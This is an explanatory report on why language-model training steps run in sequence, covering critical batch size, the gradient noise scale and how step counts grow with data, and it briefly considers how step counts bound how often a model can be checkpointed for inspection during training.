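# Serial Training Steps as a Limit on AI Progress and on Oversight During Training

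## What is a training step, and why do steps run in sequence?

Developers train an AI model through a long series of small updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Each update is called a training step. Steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Extra chips can make a step larger or faster, but they cannot run the thousandth step alongside the first. Training a large language model takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and the number of steps affects how soon a developer can finish the model. It also affects how often anyone can examine the model during training, because a complete, up-to-date version exists only between steps.

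### What happens in one step

Language models process text as tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. In pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions produce a higher loss. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a loss of roughly 1.7 for an open language model at the end of pre-training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct token.

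A step begins with a batch, a sample of the training data. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers and compute the loss. In the backward pass, they work through the layers in reverse and compute the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, write the simplest such rule as

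wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here wₜ stands for the parameters at step t, gₜ for the gradient at those parameters, and ηₜ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move.

Developers train large models with more elaborate optimizers. AdamW, a very common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate the parameter's update. These averages also carry over from one step to the next. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can test it or resume training from that point. Because the next step needs the averages as well as the parameters, a checkpoint usually contains both.

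Computing an exact gradient for a single update would require a pass over the whole training set of trillions of tokens. A batch gives a noisy estimate of that gradient (OpenAI, *How AI training scales*, 2018). The estimate is an average over the batch, so doubling the batch size (B) halves its variance.

### Why the next step has to wait

The gradient in the update rule depends on the current parameters, so step 1,001 needs parameters that do not exist until step 1,000 has finished.

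Running training steps in sequence matters to the extent that each step changes the gradient for the next. Take a model with a single parameter w and a loss of w², so that the gradient is 2w, and start at w = 10 with a learning rate of 0.4. The first step subtracts 0.4 × 20 = 8, which brings w to 2. The gradient is now 4, so the second step subtracts 1.6 and brings w to 0.4. If two machines instead compute both gradients at the starting point, each gets 20. The two updates together subtract 16, and w ends at −6, with a loss of 36 instead of 0.16. With a learning rate of 0.01, computing both gradients at the start would make almost no difference (w would end at 9.6 instead of 9.604), because the gradient hardly changes over such a short move.

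A thousand machines that start from the same parameters thus produce a thousand estimates of the same gradient. Averaging them gives a better estimate, which is used for one step with a larger batch. That step may or may not make as much progress as several steps with smaller batches.

Engineers can let part of a training step use out-of-date parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. When the loss suddenly jumped, the training system went back a short way and temporarily chose the routes with parameters from some steps earlier, while it computed everything else with current ones. This was meant to stabilize training, and steps in this mode took about 20% longer.

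Parallel work cannot always replace sequential steps. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) considers algorithms that minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function, possibly with sharp creases, by querying it at a very large number of points in each round. It proves that in n dimensions, an algorithm with fewer than roughly n^(1/3) rounds converges no faster in the worst case than one that queries a single point per round. This rules out a parallel method that would speed up every optimization problem. It does not determine how many steps a language model needs, because the theorem concerns the worst case and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

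### The arithmetic of a run

Two identities connect the quantities that matter. With D for the tokens a run processes and S for the number of steps,

D = B × S

run time = S × time per step

If the batch size changes during the run, as is common, B is its average. For example, Meta's Llama 3 405B began with 4 million tokens per batch and reached 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens, according to Li and colleagues' survey of published settings.

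This report's example run is hypothetical. It processes 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million over 90 days, which takes 937,500 steps of about 8.3 seconds each. Step counts in real runs are of the same order of magnitude. Instella-MoE's pre-training covered 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of about 16.8 million, which makes about 423,000 steps. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model processed 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so it needed at least 350,000 steps.

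The time per step depends on the model and the hardware. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips, with the same 15 trillion tokens and batch size. At half the chips' peak speed, the run would take around 17 days. It would still have 937,500 steps, each lasting about 1.6 seconds.

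Quadrupling the batch in the example run quadruples the arithmetic in each step, because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. This example assumes that the model ends up equally good after the same 15 trillion tokens and that the chips work as efficiently as before. The effect on run time then depends on the number of chips.

| | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Time per step | Run time |
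|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 16 million | 940,000 | 8.3 s | 90 days |
| Batch × 4, same chips | 64 million | 234,000 | 33 s | 90 days |
| Batch × 4, chips × 4 | 64 million | 234,000 | 8.3 s | 22.5 days |

With four times the chips, the developer could also process 60 trillion tokens in the same 90 days and 940,000 steps. These calculations assume that enlarging the batch doesn't make each token less useful for training. OpenAI found that this holds for small batches, where a developer who doubles the batch can run twice as many chips for half as long without using more total computation. For very large batches the assumption fails, and more chips no longer shorten training. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two cases.

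### How chips share a step

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four ways to divide the work.

Data parallelism gives each chip a different part of the batch. The chips run their forward and backward passes independently and combine their gradients once, before the update. If the batch stays the same, adding chips shortens the step only up to a point, because combining the gradients takes the same time however small each chip's share of the batch is. For TPU v5p chips, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the limit at about 850 tokens per chip, so a batch of 16 million tokens can use about 18,800 chips. Beyond that, more chips help only if the batch grows too. Data parallelism is thus the main way to make steps larger. In its plain form, every chip holds the entire model, but few models fit on one chip, so developers usually spread the parameters and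 the optimizer's averages over the chips as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later phases of training, calls this variant the default for models without experts.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across a group of chips. All the chips work on the same tokens at once, so this method shortens a step without enlarging the batch. However, the chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. On the same TPUs, this communication becomes the bottleneck for most models once 8 to 16 chips share a multiplication.

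In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers. Each piece of data still has to pass through all the layers in order, which takes at least as long as it would on one chip. Pipelining saves time by splitting the batch into slices, so that the first chip can start on the second slice while the next chip processes the first. It therefore shortens a step only if the batch is large enough to fill the pipeline. Pipelining also makes it possible to train models too large to fit on one chip.

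Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across different chips. This divides the arithmetic of a step, which can shorten the step, and lets the model have many more parameters. The chips must communicate in every block of layers, first to send tokens to their experts and then to merge the results.

Developers combine these methods. The Falcon-180B training run, for instance, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8). All four methods divide the work within a step without changing the order of the steps.

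Developers often use additional chips to process more samples in each step. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose training moved partway through from one GPU to eight GPUs of a different type. The batch grew from 480 samples to 2,048. The time per step rose from 10.5 seconds to 11.9, while the number of samples processed per second rose 3.7-fold.

Amdahl's law helps explain why shortening a step becomes difficult. It states that the share of a job that must run in sequence limits how much the job can be sped up. If that share is 5%, no number of processors can make the job more than 20 times faster. In a training step, the sequential share includes the passage from layer to layer and latency, the time spent waiting for signals between chips. The law applies to a job of fixed size, but a larger batch adds work that chips can do simultaneously, so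 the sequential share shrinks.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

In pre-training, the data exist before the run begins, so the chips can load the next batch while they are still working on the current one. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, much of the data for each step has to come from a recent version of the model itself. The model generates attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The step still ends with a gradient and an update to the parameters, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reinforcement learning phases tend to have far fewer steps than pre-training. One reinforcement learning stage in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* took 1,400 steps, compared with 423,000 for pre-training. But a step that includes generating long answers can take much longer, so step counts are a poor guide to the phases' relative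 length in days.

A finished model also works in sequence when it reasons through a problem, because it produces one token after another and each depends on those before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems require such a chain of computation. In its Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on the others, and more processors do not help. The paper adds that a problem can be sequential in general and still allow a parallel solution in most cases that arise in practice. The hypothesis is about the computation behind an answer, during which the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas a training step changes them. The number of training steps does not determine how long a model reasons before it answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's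 reasoning takes up part of each training step.

OpenAI argued in 2018 that parallel training matters in practice because it affects the pace of AI progress. Faster training makes more powerful models possible and lets researchers run experiments in quicker succession. If larger batches eventually stop helping, does the remaining sequence of steps limit how fast AI can improve, however many chips developers buy? The sequence also matters for oversight, because developers could save a checkpoint after each step. The example run has about 940,000 steps, one every 8.3 seconds, while a run with batches four times as large has only 234,000. Does the number of steps limit how finely developers can inspect a model during training, or do they reach some other limit long before that?

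## Why do larger batches stop saving steps?

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, which allows a longer step. Once the estimate almost equals the true gradient, adding more data to the batch barely changes the step, and each new step still requires a new gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives a formula for this transition by calculating how much a single step can lower the loss at a given batch size, then adding up the steps of a whole run.

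### How far one noisy step can lower the loss

Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and g the estimate of G from a batch of B examples. The estimate is correct on average but varies from batch to batch. The covariance matrix Σ measures how widely the gradients of single examples scatter around G. Averaging over B independent examples reduces the covariance to Σ/B.

For a short move, a second-order expansion approximates the new loss:

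L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η Gᵀg + ½ η² gᵀHg

The term η Gᵀg is how much the loss would drop if the slope stayed the same along the whole step. The slope changes, and the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how. Its entries are large where the loss curves sharply. The last term corrects for this curvature, which in a valley makes the drop smaller.

The next move is to average over all the batches that the developer might have drawn. The average of Gᵀg is |G|², the squared length of the true gradient. The average of gᵀHg has one part that comes from the true gradient and another that comes from the scatter, so

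expected drop = η|G|² − ½ η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The batch size appears only in the curvature term. On a straight slope the errors of different batches would cancel out. In a valley they do not, because errors in either direction tend to leave the model higher up the sides.

As the learning rate η grows, the expected drop first rises and then falls. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best learning rate, and inserting that rate gives

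best expected drop = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

with

ΔL_max = |G|⁴ / (2 GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Here ΔL_max is the most that one step with an exact gradient could reduce the loss, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. The best learning rate shrinks by the same factor, 1 + B_noise/B. Doubling a batch far smaller than the noise scale nearly doubles the gain from each step. At B = B_noise, a step achieves exactly half of ΔL_max, and with a far larger batch it achieves almost all of it.

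In the earlier one-parameter model, the loss is w² and training starts at w = 10, so the true gradient is 20. If the gradients of single examples scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 40, their variance is 1,600 and the noise scale is 1,600 / 20² = 4. With the best learning rate for each batch size, a step on one example lowers the starting loss of 100 by 20 on average. A step on four examples lowers it by 50, a step on 16 by 80, and a step on 64 by 94. Quadrupling the batch from one example to four therefore makes the reduction 2.5 times as large, but quadrupling it from 16 to 64 increases the reduction by less than a fifth.

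If training reduces w to 2 and the scatter stays the same, the gradient falls to 4 and the noise scale rises to 100. This is why McCandlish and colleagues expected larger batches to become more useful as training proceeds.

### A noise scale that developers can measure

The Hessian of a large model is expensive to compute. McCandlish and colleagues therefore mostly used a simplified noise scale,

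B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

which is the variance of the gradient, summed over all parameters, divided by the gradient's squared length. It equals the full noise scale if the loss curves equally in every direction. It also has a direct meaning: the expected squared error of a batch's gradient, as a fraction of |G|², is B_simple/B.

Researchers can estimate this number during data-parallel training with almost no extra computation. Noise makes gradients longer on average, and the expected squared length of a batch's gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Comparing the squared lengths of the chips' gradients before and after the system averages them gives two equations for the two unknowns. In the one-parameter example, the average squared length is 800 for batches of 4 and 500 for batches of 16, so the squared gradient is 400 and the variance is 1,600. Real measurements fluctuate, so researchers average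 their estimates of the squared gradient and the variance over many steps before taking the ratio.

### From one step to a whole run

A step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much progress as a step with an exact gradient. Matching one exact step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B steps with batch size B, which process B + B_noise examples in total.

Suppose that a run with exact gradients would reach some target loss in S_min steps. Adding up over those steps gives the totals for a run with batches of size B:

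S = S_min + D_min/B

D = D_min + B × S_min

D_min, the smallest amount of data that can reach the target, is the sum of the noise scales at all the exact steps. A run's data use approaches D_min as its batches shrink, and its step count approaches S_min, the smallest number of steps that can reach the target, as its batches grow. The formula for S has the same form as Amdahl's law, with S_min as the sequential part.

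McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = D_min/S_min, which in this model is the average noise scale over the exact steps. With it, the two totals become

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Multiplying the two excesses removes the batch size and leaves a hyperbola:

(S/S_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

A developer can move along this curve by changing the batch size, but taking fewer steps requires more data, and vice versa. The table gives three points on the curve. Its last two columns are based on the illustrative assumption that the example run's batch size of 16 million tokens equals the critical batch size for the loss the run reaches.

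| Batch size | Steps | Data | Example run: steps | Example run: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B_crit/4 | 5 × S_min | 1.25 × D_min | 2.3 million | 9.4 trillion |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × D_min | 940,000 | 15 trillion |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 × S_min | 5 × D_min | 590,000 | 37.5 trillion |

If the example run follows the hyperbola, quadrupling its batch and its chips cuts it from 90 days to about 56, not to the 22.5 calculated earlier, and multiplies total chip time by 2.5. Even unlimited chips could not bring the run below 45 days unless they also shortened each 8.3-second step.

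### Where to draw the line

The hyperbola bends gradually, so the point at which batches become too large is a matter of convention. At McCandlish and colleagues' B_crit, a run needs twice the minimum data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition for language models. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) set the threshold much lower, at the batch size where a run takes 20% more steps, and so 20% more data, than perfect scaling would predict.

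On the same curve, 20% extra data corresponds to B/B_crit = 0.2, so Bergsma and colleagues multiply the batch sizes of Zhang and colleagues by five before comparing them with their own. A critical batch size of 4 million tokens in one paper and 20 million in another may therefore describe the same training behavior. A run at the 20% point takes 6 × S_min steps, three times as many as a run at B_crit.

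The factor of five is exact only in theory, because Zhang and colleagues measure the extra data against a real baseline run with batches of 256 sequences, which already uses somewhat more than D_min. The 20% point in their formula is 0.2 × B_crit plus 1.2 times the baseline batch size. If the baseline batch is a tenth of B_crit, the two definitions differ by a factor of about three.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continue training from a checkpoint with several batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each. They define the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss is no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. This definition does not correspond to any fixed point on the hyperbola. It measures how far the batch can grow without harm, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The result depends on the length of the trial and on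 the tolerance, which they describe as arbitrary.

Some papers also report an "optimal" batch size, which usually means the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. It is normally smaller than the critical batch size under any of these definitions.

### An early test on 35 workloads

While OpenAI's researchers worked on their formula, a team at Google measured the relationship between batch size and training steps without assuming a formula. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of model, data set and training algorithm. The workloads covered six families of neural network and seven data sets of images or text. For each batch size, the team counted the steps a model took to first reach a chosen error on data held back from training.

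Shallue and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, the momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) and any learning rate schedule separately for every batch size, usually with 100 trials each. Many earlier studies had tuned these settings at a single batch size and used a rule of thumb for the rest, which favored batch sizes close to the tuned one. They argue that this, together with different training budgets, explains much of the earlier disagreement about whether large batches harm a model. A fixed amount of data favors small batches, which allow more steps, while a fixed number of steps favors large batches, which use more data. With careful tuning, the team found no evidence that large batches make a model worse on new data.

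All the workloads had the same three regimes. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of steps, which the team called perfect scaling. Then returns diminished, and each doubling cut the steps by less than half. Finally the curve went flat, and larger batches saved no steps. The hyperbola has the same shape. Going from one-sixteenth to one-eighth of B_crit cuts the steps by 47%, while going from 8 to 16 times B_crit cuts them by only 6%.

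The position of the bend varied enormously. Perfect scaling ended at batches of 16 to 8,192 examples, and the largest useful batch ranged from roughly 512 to 65,536. *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* (Shallue and Dahl, 2019), a summary of the study, contrasts two image classifiers. ResNet-8, a small model trained on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, gained nothing beyond 1,024 images per batch, while the larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, was still gaining at 65,536.

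No simple property of the workload predicted these differences. The size of the data set had no consistent effect. For example, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could use slightly larger batches on news text than on a set of web pages about a thousand times as large. Narrower transformers could use larger batches than wider ones, but for other networks width made little difference. The training algorithm mattered a great deal. For ResNet-8, adding momentum raised the largest batch size with perfect scaling from 16 images to 256.

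### How well the noise scale predicts the bend

In its 2018 article, OpenAI suggested that gradient noise explains much of the variation the Google team had found. If so, a developer could measure the noise scale during one run instead of searching over batch sizes, which takes many runs. McCandlish and colleagues tested this by fitting the hyperbola to full training runs at many batch sizes and comparing the resulting B_crit with the simplified noise scale, averaged over a run. They trained image classifiers, a language model, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and agents that play video games such as Dota.

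| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 images | 900 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 500 images | 4,000 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder for house numbers | 40 images | 2 |
| Language model on news text | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 3 million frames | 300,000 |

The critical batch sizes in this table differ by a factor of 75,000, and the noise scale roughly tracks them. For any single task, however, it can be eight times too high or 20 times too low. A developer can use it to decide whether to try batches of hundreds or of millions, but it is too imprecise for choosing between 4 million tokens and 16 million, a choice that changes the length of a large run by weeks.

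The errors seem to depend on the type of model. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale in 433 runs with the AdamW optimizer. The noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for image classifiers and underestimate it for models that generate text or images, whichever common definition of it the paper used. McCandlish and colleagues had seen errors in the same directions for their image classifiers and autoencoder, but had no explanation for them. Merrill and colleagues found the noise scale far too low to be usable for the OLMo language models.

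### What the derivation leaves out

Merrill and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions in the derivation. One is that training uses plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers divide each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's typical size. In a small batch, most of that size is noise. A larger batch reduces the noise and therefore the divisor, which lengthens the step even if the learning rate stays the same. According to the derivation, the best learning rate for small batches grows in proportion to the batch size. With Adam, it often grows only with about the square root of the batch size, and McCandlish and colleagues measured exponents between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task. They also tried computing the noise scale from gradients that Adam had already rescaled, with mixed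 results. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) redefines the noise scale for optimizers that do not follow the plain gradient.

The simplified noise scale also assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. Suppose a model has two parameters, each with a gradient of 1, and the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. Suppose also that the variance of the gradient is 10 along the first and 1,000 along the second. The simplified noise scale is 1,010/2 = 505. The full noise scale weights each direction by its curvature and is 2,000/101, or about 20. A developer who relied on the simplified number would choose a batch 25 times too large.

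An experiment in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) indicates how much a few steep directions can matter in practice. Making the batch 16 times larger partway through a language model's pre-training left its loss higher than with small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped. Much of the harm therefore came from a tiny part of the parameter space, which a noise scale that averages over all directions can easily miss.

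Another difficulty is that the derivation assumes the learning rate is always the one that lowers the loss most in the next step. McCandlish and colleagues report that when they trained in this greedy way with nearly exact gradients, the best step length shrank after a few productive steps and progress almost stopped. In ordinary training runs, they found that the average update was about twice as long as the greedy optimum, probably because the parameters swing back and forth across the steepest valleys. Real training therefore does not take the steps that the formula describes, but in their experiments the formula still predicted the relative speed of different batch sizes well.

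The measured noise scale depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by about the same factor, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A lower learning rate lets the model settle closer to the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the gradient is small compared with its noise. Aach and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could shift a language model's noise scale almost tenfold. However, when they chose the best learning rate for each batch size, runs whose batch sizes differed by up to a factor of 16 had very similar noise scales. The measurement is therefore of little use unless it comes from a well-tuned run.

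### Is the best batch a single example?

Experiments with AdamW contradict the formula D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit), which implies that smaller batches always need less data, down to a batch of one example. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on the same 12 billion tokens at eight batch sizes. For each size they tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of about 500,000 tokens. It was higher with batches of 16.5 million tokens (2.891), as the formula predicts, but also with batches of 129,000 tokens (2.579), where the formula predicts a lower loss.

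The rise at small batch sizes is slight, and Bergsma and colleagues do not know its cause. They suggest that very small batches may need different settings for Adam's running averages, which they did not tune. If so, the contradiction would come from the tuning rather than a flaw in the formula. The rise matters little for large runs, because developers who want to use many chips have no reason to choose tiny batches.

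*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The researchers studied training with a constant learning rate, which many developers now use for most of a run before lowering the rate at the end. At first, larger batches needed more data to reach a given loss, as the hyperbola predicts. Later the loss curves crossed, and larger batches needed less data. The researchers concluded that the theory fails in this setting. They replaced the hyperbola with a curve that has a best batch size for each target loss and a minimum batch size below which a run never reaches the target.

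However, their fitting experiments used one learning rate for all batch sizes, while the hyperbola assumes that the developer tunes the rate for each. In the one-parameter example, with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, steps on single examples stop improving at an average loss of about 44 because noise keeps pushing w away from the minimum. Steps on 16 examples get down to about 2.8. Steps on single examples therefore never reach a target between these values, however much data they use, and the loss curves must cross before the larger batches reach it. Lowering the learning rate would let small batches keep improving, so the crossing probably reflects the fixed learning rate, at least in part. It still matters to a developer who has already chosen a learning rate and must choose a batch size.

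### The curve as an empirical fit

Researchers can use the hyperbola without accepting its derivation. They train models at several batch sizes, record how many steps and how much data each run needs to reach the same loss, and fit S_min and D_min to the results without using the noise scale.

Used this way, the curve still fits results from modern optimizers. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW to train about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Because they lowered the learning rate over each run, they could not simply record when a run passed the target loss. Instead, they trained with several amounts of data at each batch size, fitted a curve of loss against data, and used it to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach the target. The hyperbola fitted these estimates well across model sizes and target losses, except at very small batches.

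Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result. They too used Adam with a constant learning rate, but they tuned the settings for different batch sizes and evaluated a running average of the parameters instead of the latest values. They first fitted the formula S = a + b/B^α, in which the exponent α could take any value. Fixing α at 1, which turns the formula into the hyperbola, gave nearly identical forecasts. This suggests that neither Adam nor a constant learning rate is enough to make the results depart from the hyperbola when the settings are well tuned.

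S_min is the least certain part of such a fit, because it describes a run with an unlimited batch size, which nobody can train. A researcher who tests batches only up to B_crit never sees a run with fewer than 2 × S_min steps and has to extrapolate to S_min. The flat stretches that Shallue and colleagues observed, including for small transformer language models, are direct evidence that a minimum exists. They also found that the minimum depends on the training algorithm. For several of their workloads, adding momentum significantly reduced the steps needed at large batch sizes.

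## How does the step count grow as training runs grow?

The number of steps in a training run is the amount of data divided by the batch size. A run could process ten times as much data in the same number of steps if the critical batch size grew as fast as the data, but it would need ten times as many steps if the critical batch size stayed the same. Most measurements fall between these extremes and suggest that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so the number of steps does too.

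### The 2020 answer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the critical batch size depended only on the loss (L) that the model had reached:

B_crit = 200 million tokens / L^4.8

Under this rule, the critical batch size roughly doubles whenever the loss falls by 13%. A larger model can use larger batches only because it reaches a lower loss. For the largest models the team could train, the formula gave a critical batch size of 1 to 2 million tokens at the end of training.

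The growth in steps follows from how the other quantities grow with compute (C). The loss fell as C^−0.05, so the critical batch size grew as C^0.24. It was best to use most of the extra compute for a larger model, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73. Compute is proportional to parameters × batch size × steps, so the number of steps grew as C^0.03 (1 − 0.73 − 0.24 = 0.03). At that rate, a billion times more compute would need less than twice as many steps, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the true exponent might even be zero.

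Later research changed the estimates of how both data and batch size grow with compute. In the 2020 analysis, data grew only as C^0.27. The 2022 Chinchilla study replaced this with a rule of thumb that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Data then grows as C^0.5, so there is much more text to divide into batches. The 2020 analysis also had batch size growing almost as fast as data, as C^0.24, but newer experiments do not support this.

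### Data matters more than model size

Developers usually scale up training by enlarging the model and the data set together, which lowers the loss. The larger model, the larger data set or the lower loss could therefore explain why the critical batch size grows. Zhang and colleagues separated these factors in three sets of experiments with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

In the first set, data grew in proportion to model size, and the critical batch size grew as N^0.47, where N is the number of parameters. In the second, every model trained toward the loss that it reached after about 3.07 billion tokens, and the exponent dropped to 0.087. An eightfold increase in model size thus raised the critical batch size 2.7-fold when the data grew too, but only 1.2-fold when they did not. In the third set, a model with 302 million parameters trained on between about a quarter and four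 times the Chinchilla amount of data. Its critical batch size rose about as much as when model and data grew together. The formula fitted to these runs, at the team's threshold of 20% extra data, is

B = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

Making the models deeper instead of wider, or training them on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 512, hardly changed the results. Zhang and colleagues also offer theoretical reasons for the pattern. In the limit of very wide networks, training no longer depends on width, so the critical batch size can't either. For least-squares regression, a much simpler problem than language modeling, they prove that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below one half when noise is the main source of error. These arguments support the direction of the result but don't establish the exponent of 0.47 for language models.

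Bergsma and colleagues covered a wider range of training lengths, from 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They used different data, a learning rate that fell to zero and a different tuning method, and still found an exponent of 0.462. When they included their larger runs in the fit, the exponent rose to between 0.49 and 0.53. When both teams' formulas are converted to the same definition of the critical batch size, their leading constants differ by only 19%.

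Their data also contradict the 2020 rule. When they plotted critical batch size against loss, models of different sizes fell on different lines. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different critical batch sizes, and the smaller model, which needed more data to reach that loss, has the larger critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues had compared only two models on this point, and a square-root relationship is easy to miss because doubling the data raises the critical batch size by only about 40%.

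An older result provides a rough check on Bergsma and colleagues' formula, which gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for the 85 billion tokens used to train BERT, an early language model. Experiments with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, had shown no gain in speed from doubling the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. The formula gets the order of magnitude right. However, the hyperbola predicts that this doubling would still save almost 30% of the steps, so something else probably limited the speed as well.

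Another result fits Bergsma and colleagues' formula less well. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 10.4 billion tokens, the best loss varied by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The formula puts the critical batch size for this amount of data at about 4 million tokens, so the largest batches should have needed around 40% more data than the smallest to reach the same loss. That would normally cause a much bigger difference in loss when the amount of data is fixed. The formula's constant may therefore depend heavily on the training method, even if the exponent does not.

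### How the critical batch size changes during a run

These formulas give one critical batch size for a whole run. Merrill and colleagues ran their short trials from many checkpoints of the open models OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, which is further evidence against a rule based on loss alone, because a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data. The gradient noise scale was far below the critical batch size for both models, and for OLMo 7B it also followed a different trend.

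If the critical batch size really does plateau, the number of steps eventually grows in proportion to the data, not to its square root. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root law. Their method may also produce a plateau where none exists. The 2-billion-token trials last only about 120 steps at the plateau batch size, and the loss jumps whenever the batch size changes. Larger batches leave the model fewer steps to recover before the trial ends. They acknowledge that longer trials could give higher estimates of the critical batch size.

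Small batches are needed only early in training, so Merrill and colleagues tested batch size warmup, which increases the batch size as training proceeds. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. The batch size began at 1,024 documents and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Two comparison runs kept it at 1,024 or 4,096 documents throughout. The last column shows the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte of text.

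| Batch (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | – | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Warmup gave the lowest training loss, but all three results lie within 0.01 of one another, which the team counts as "no harm" in its own measurements. The small-batch run did best on the benchmark answers. The table therefore supports the claim that warmup saves many steps with little or no harm to the model, but it is weak evidence that warmup improves the model. It also shows that using large batches from the start did little damage.

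The share of steps saved grows with the length of the run, because the number of early small-batch steps is fixed. The original OLMo 1B run processed 4 trillion tokens. With the same warmup schedule, a run of that length would take about 290,000 steps, 70% fewer than the 950,000 it would take at a constant batch size of 1,024 documents.

Developers can also use a growing batch to improve the model instead of saving steps. Zhou and colleagues fitted their curves to five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best batch size rose as the loss fell. They then trained larger models with a batch that grew from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, increasing every 125 billion tokens. These models had a lower loss and better scores on two knowledge tests than models with a constant batch of 4 million. This advantage almost vanished when the team reduced the weight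 decay. Over 500 billion tokens, the growing batch takes about 140,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the constant batch.

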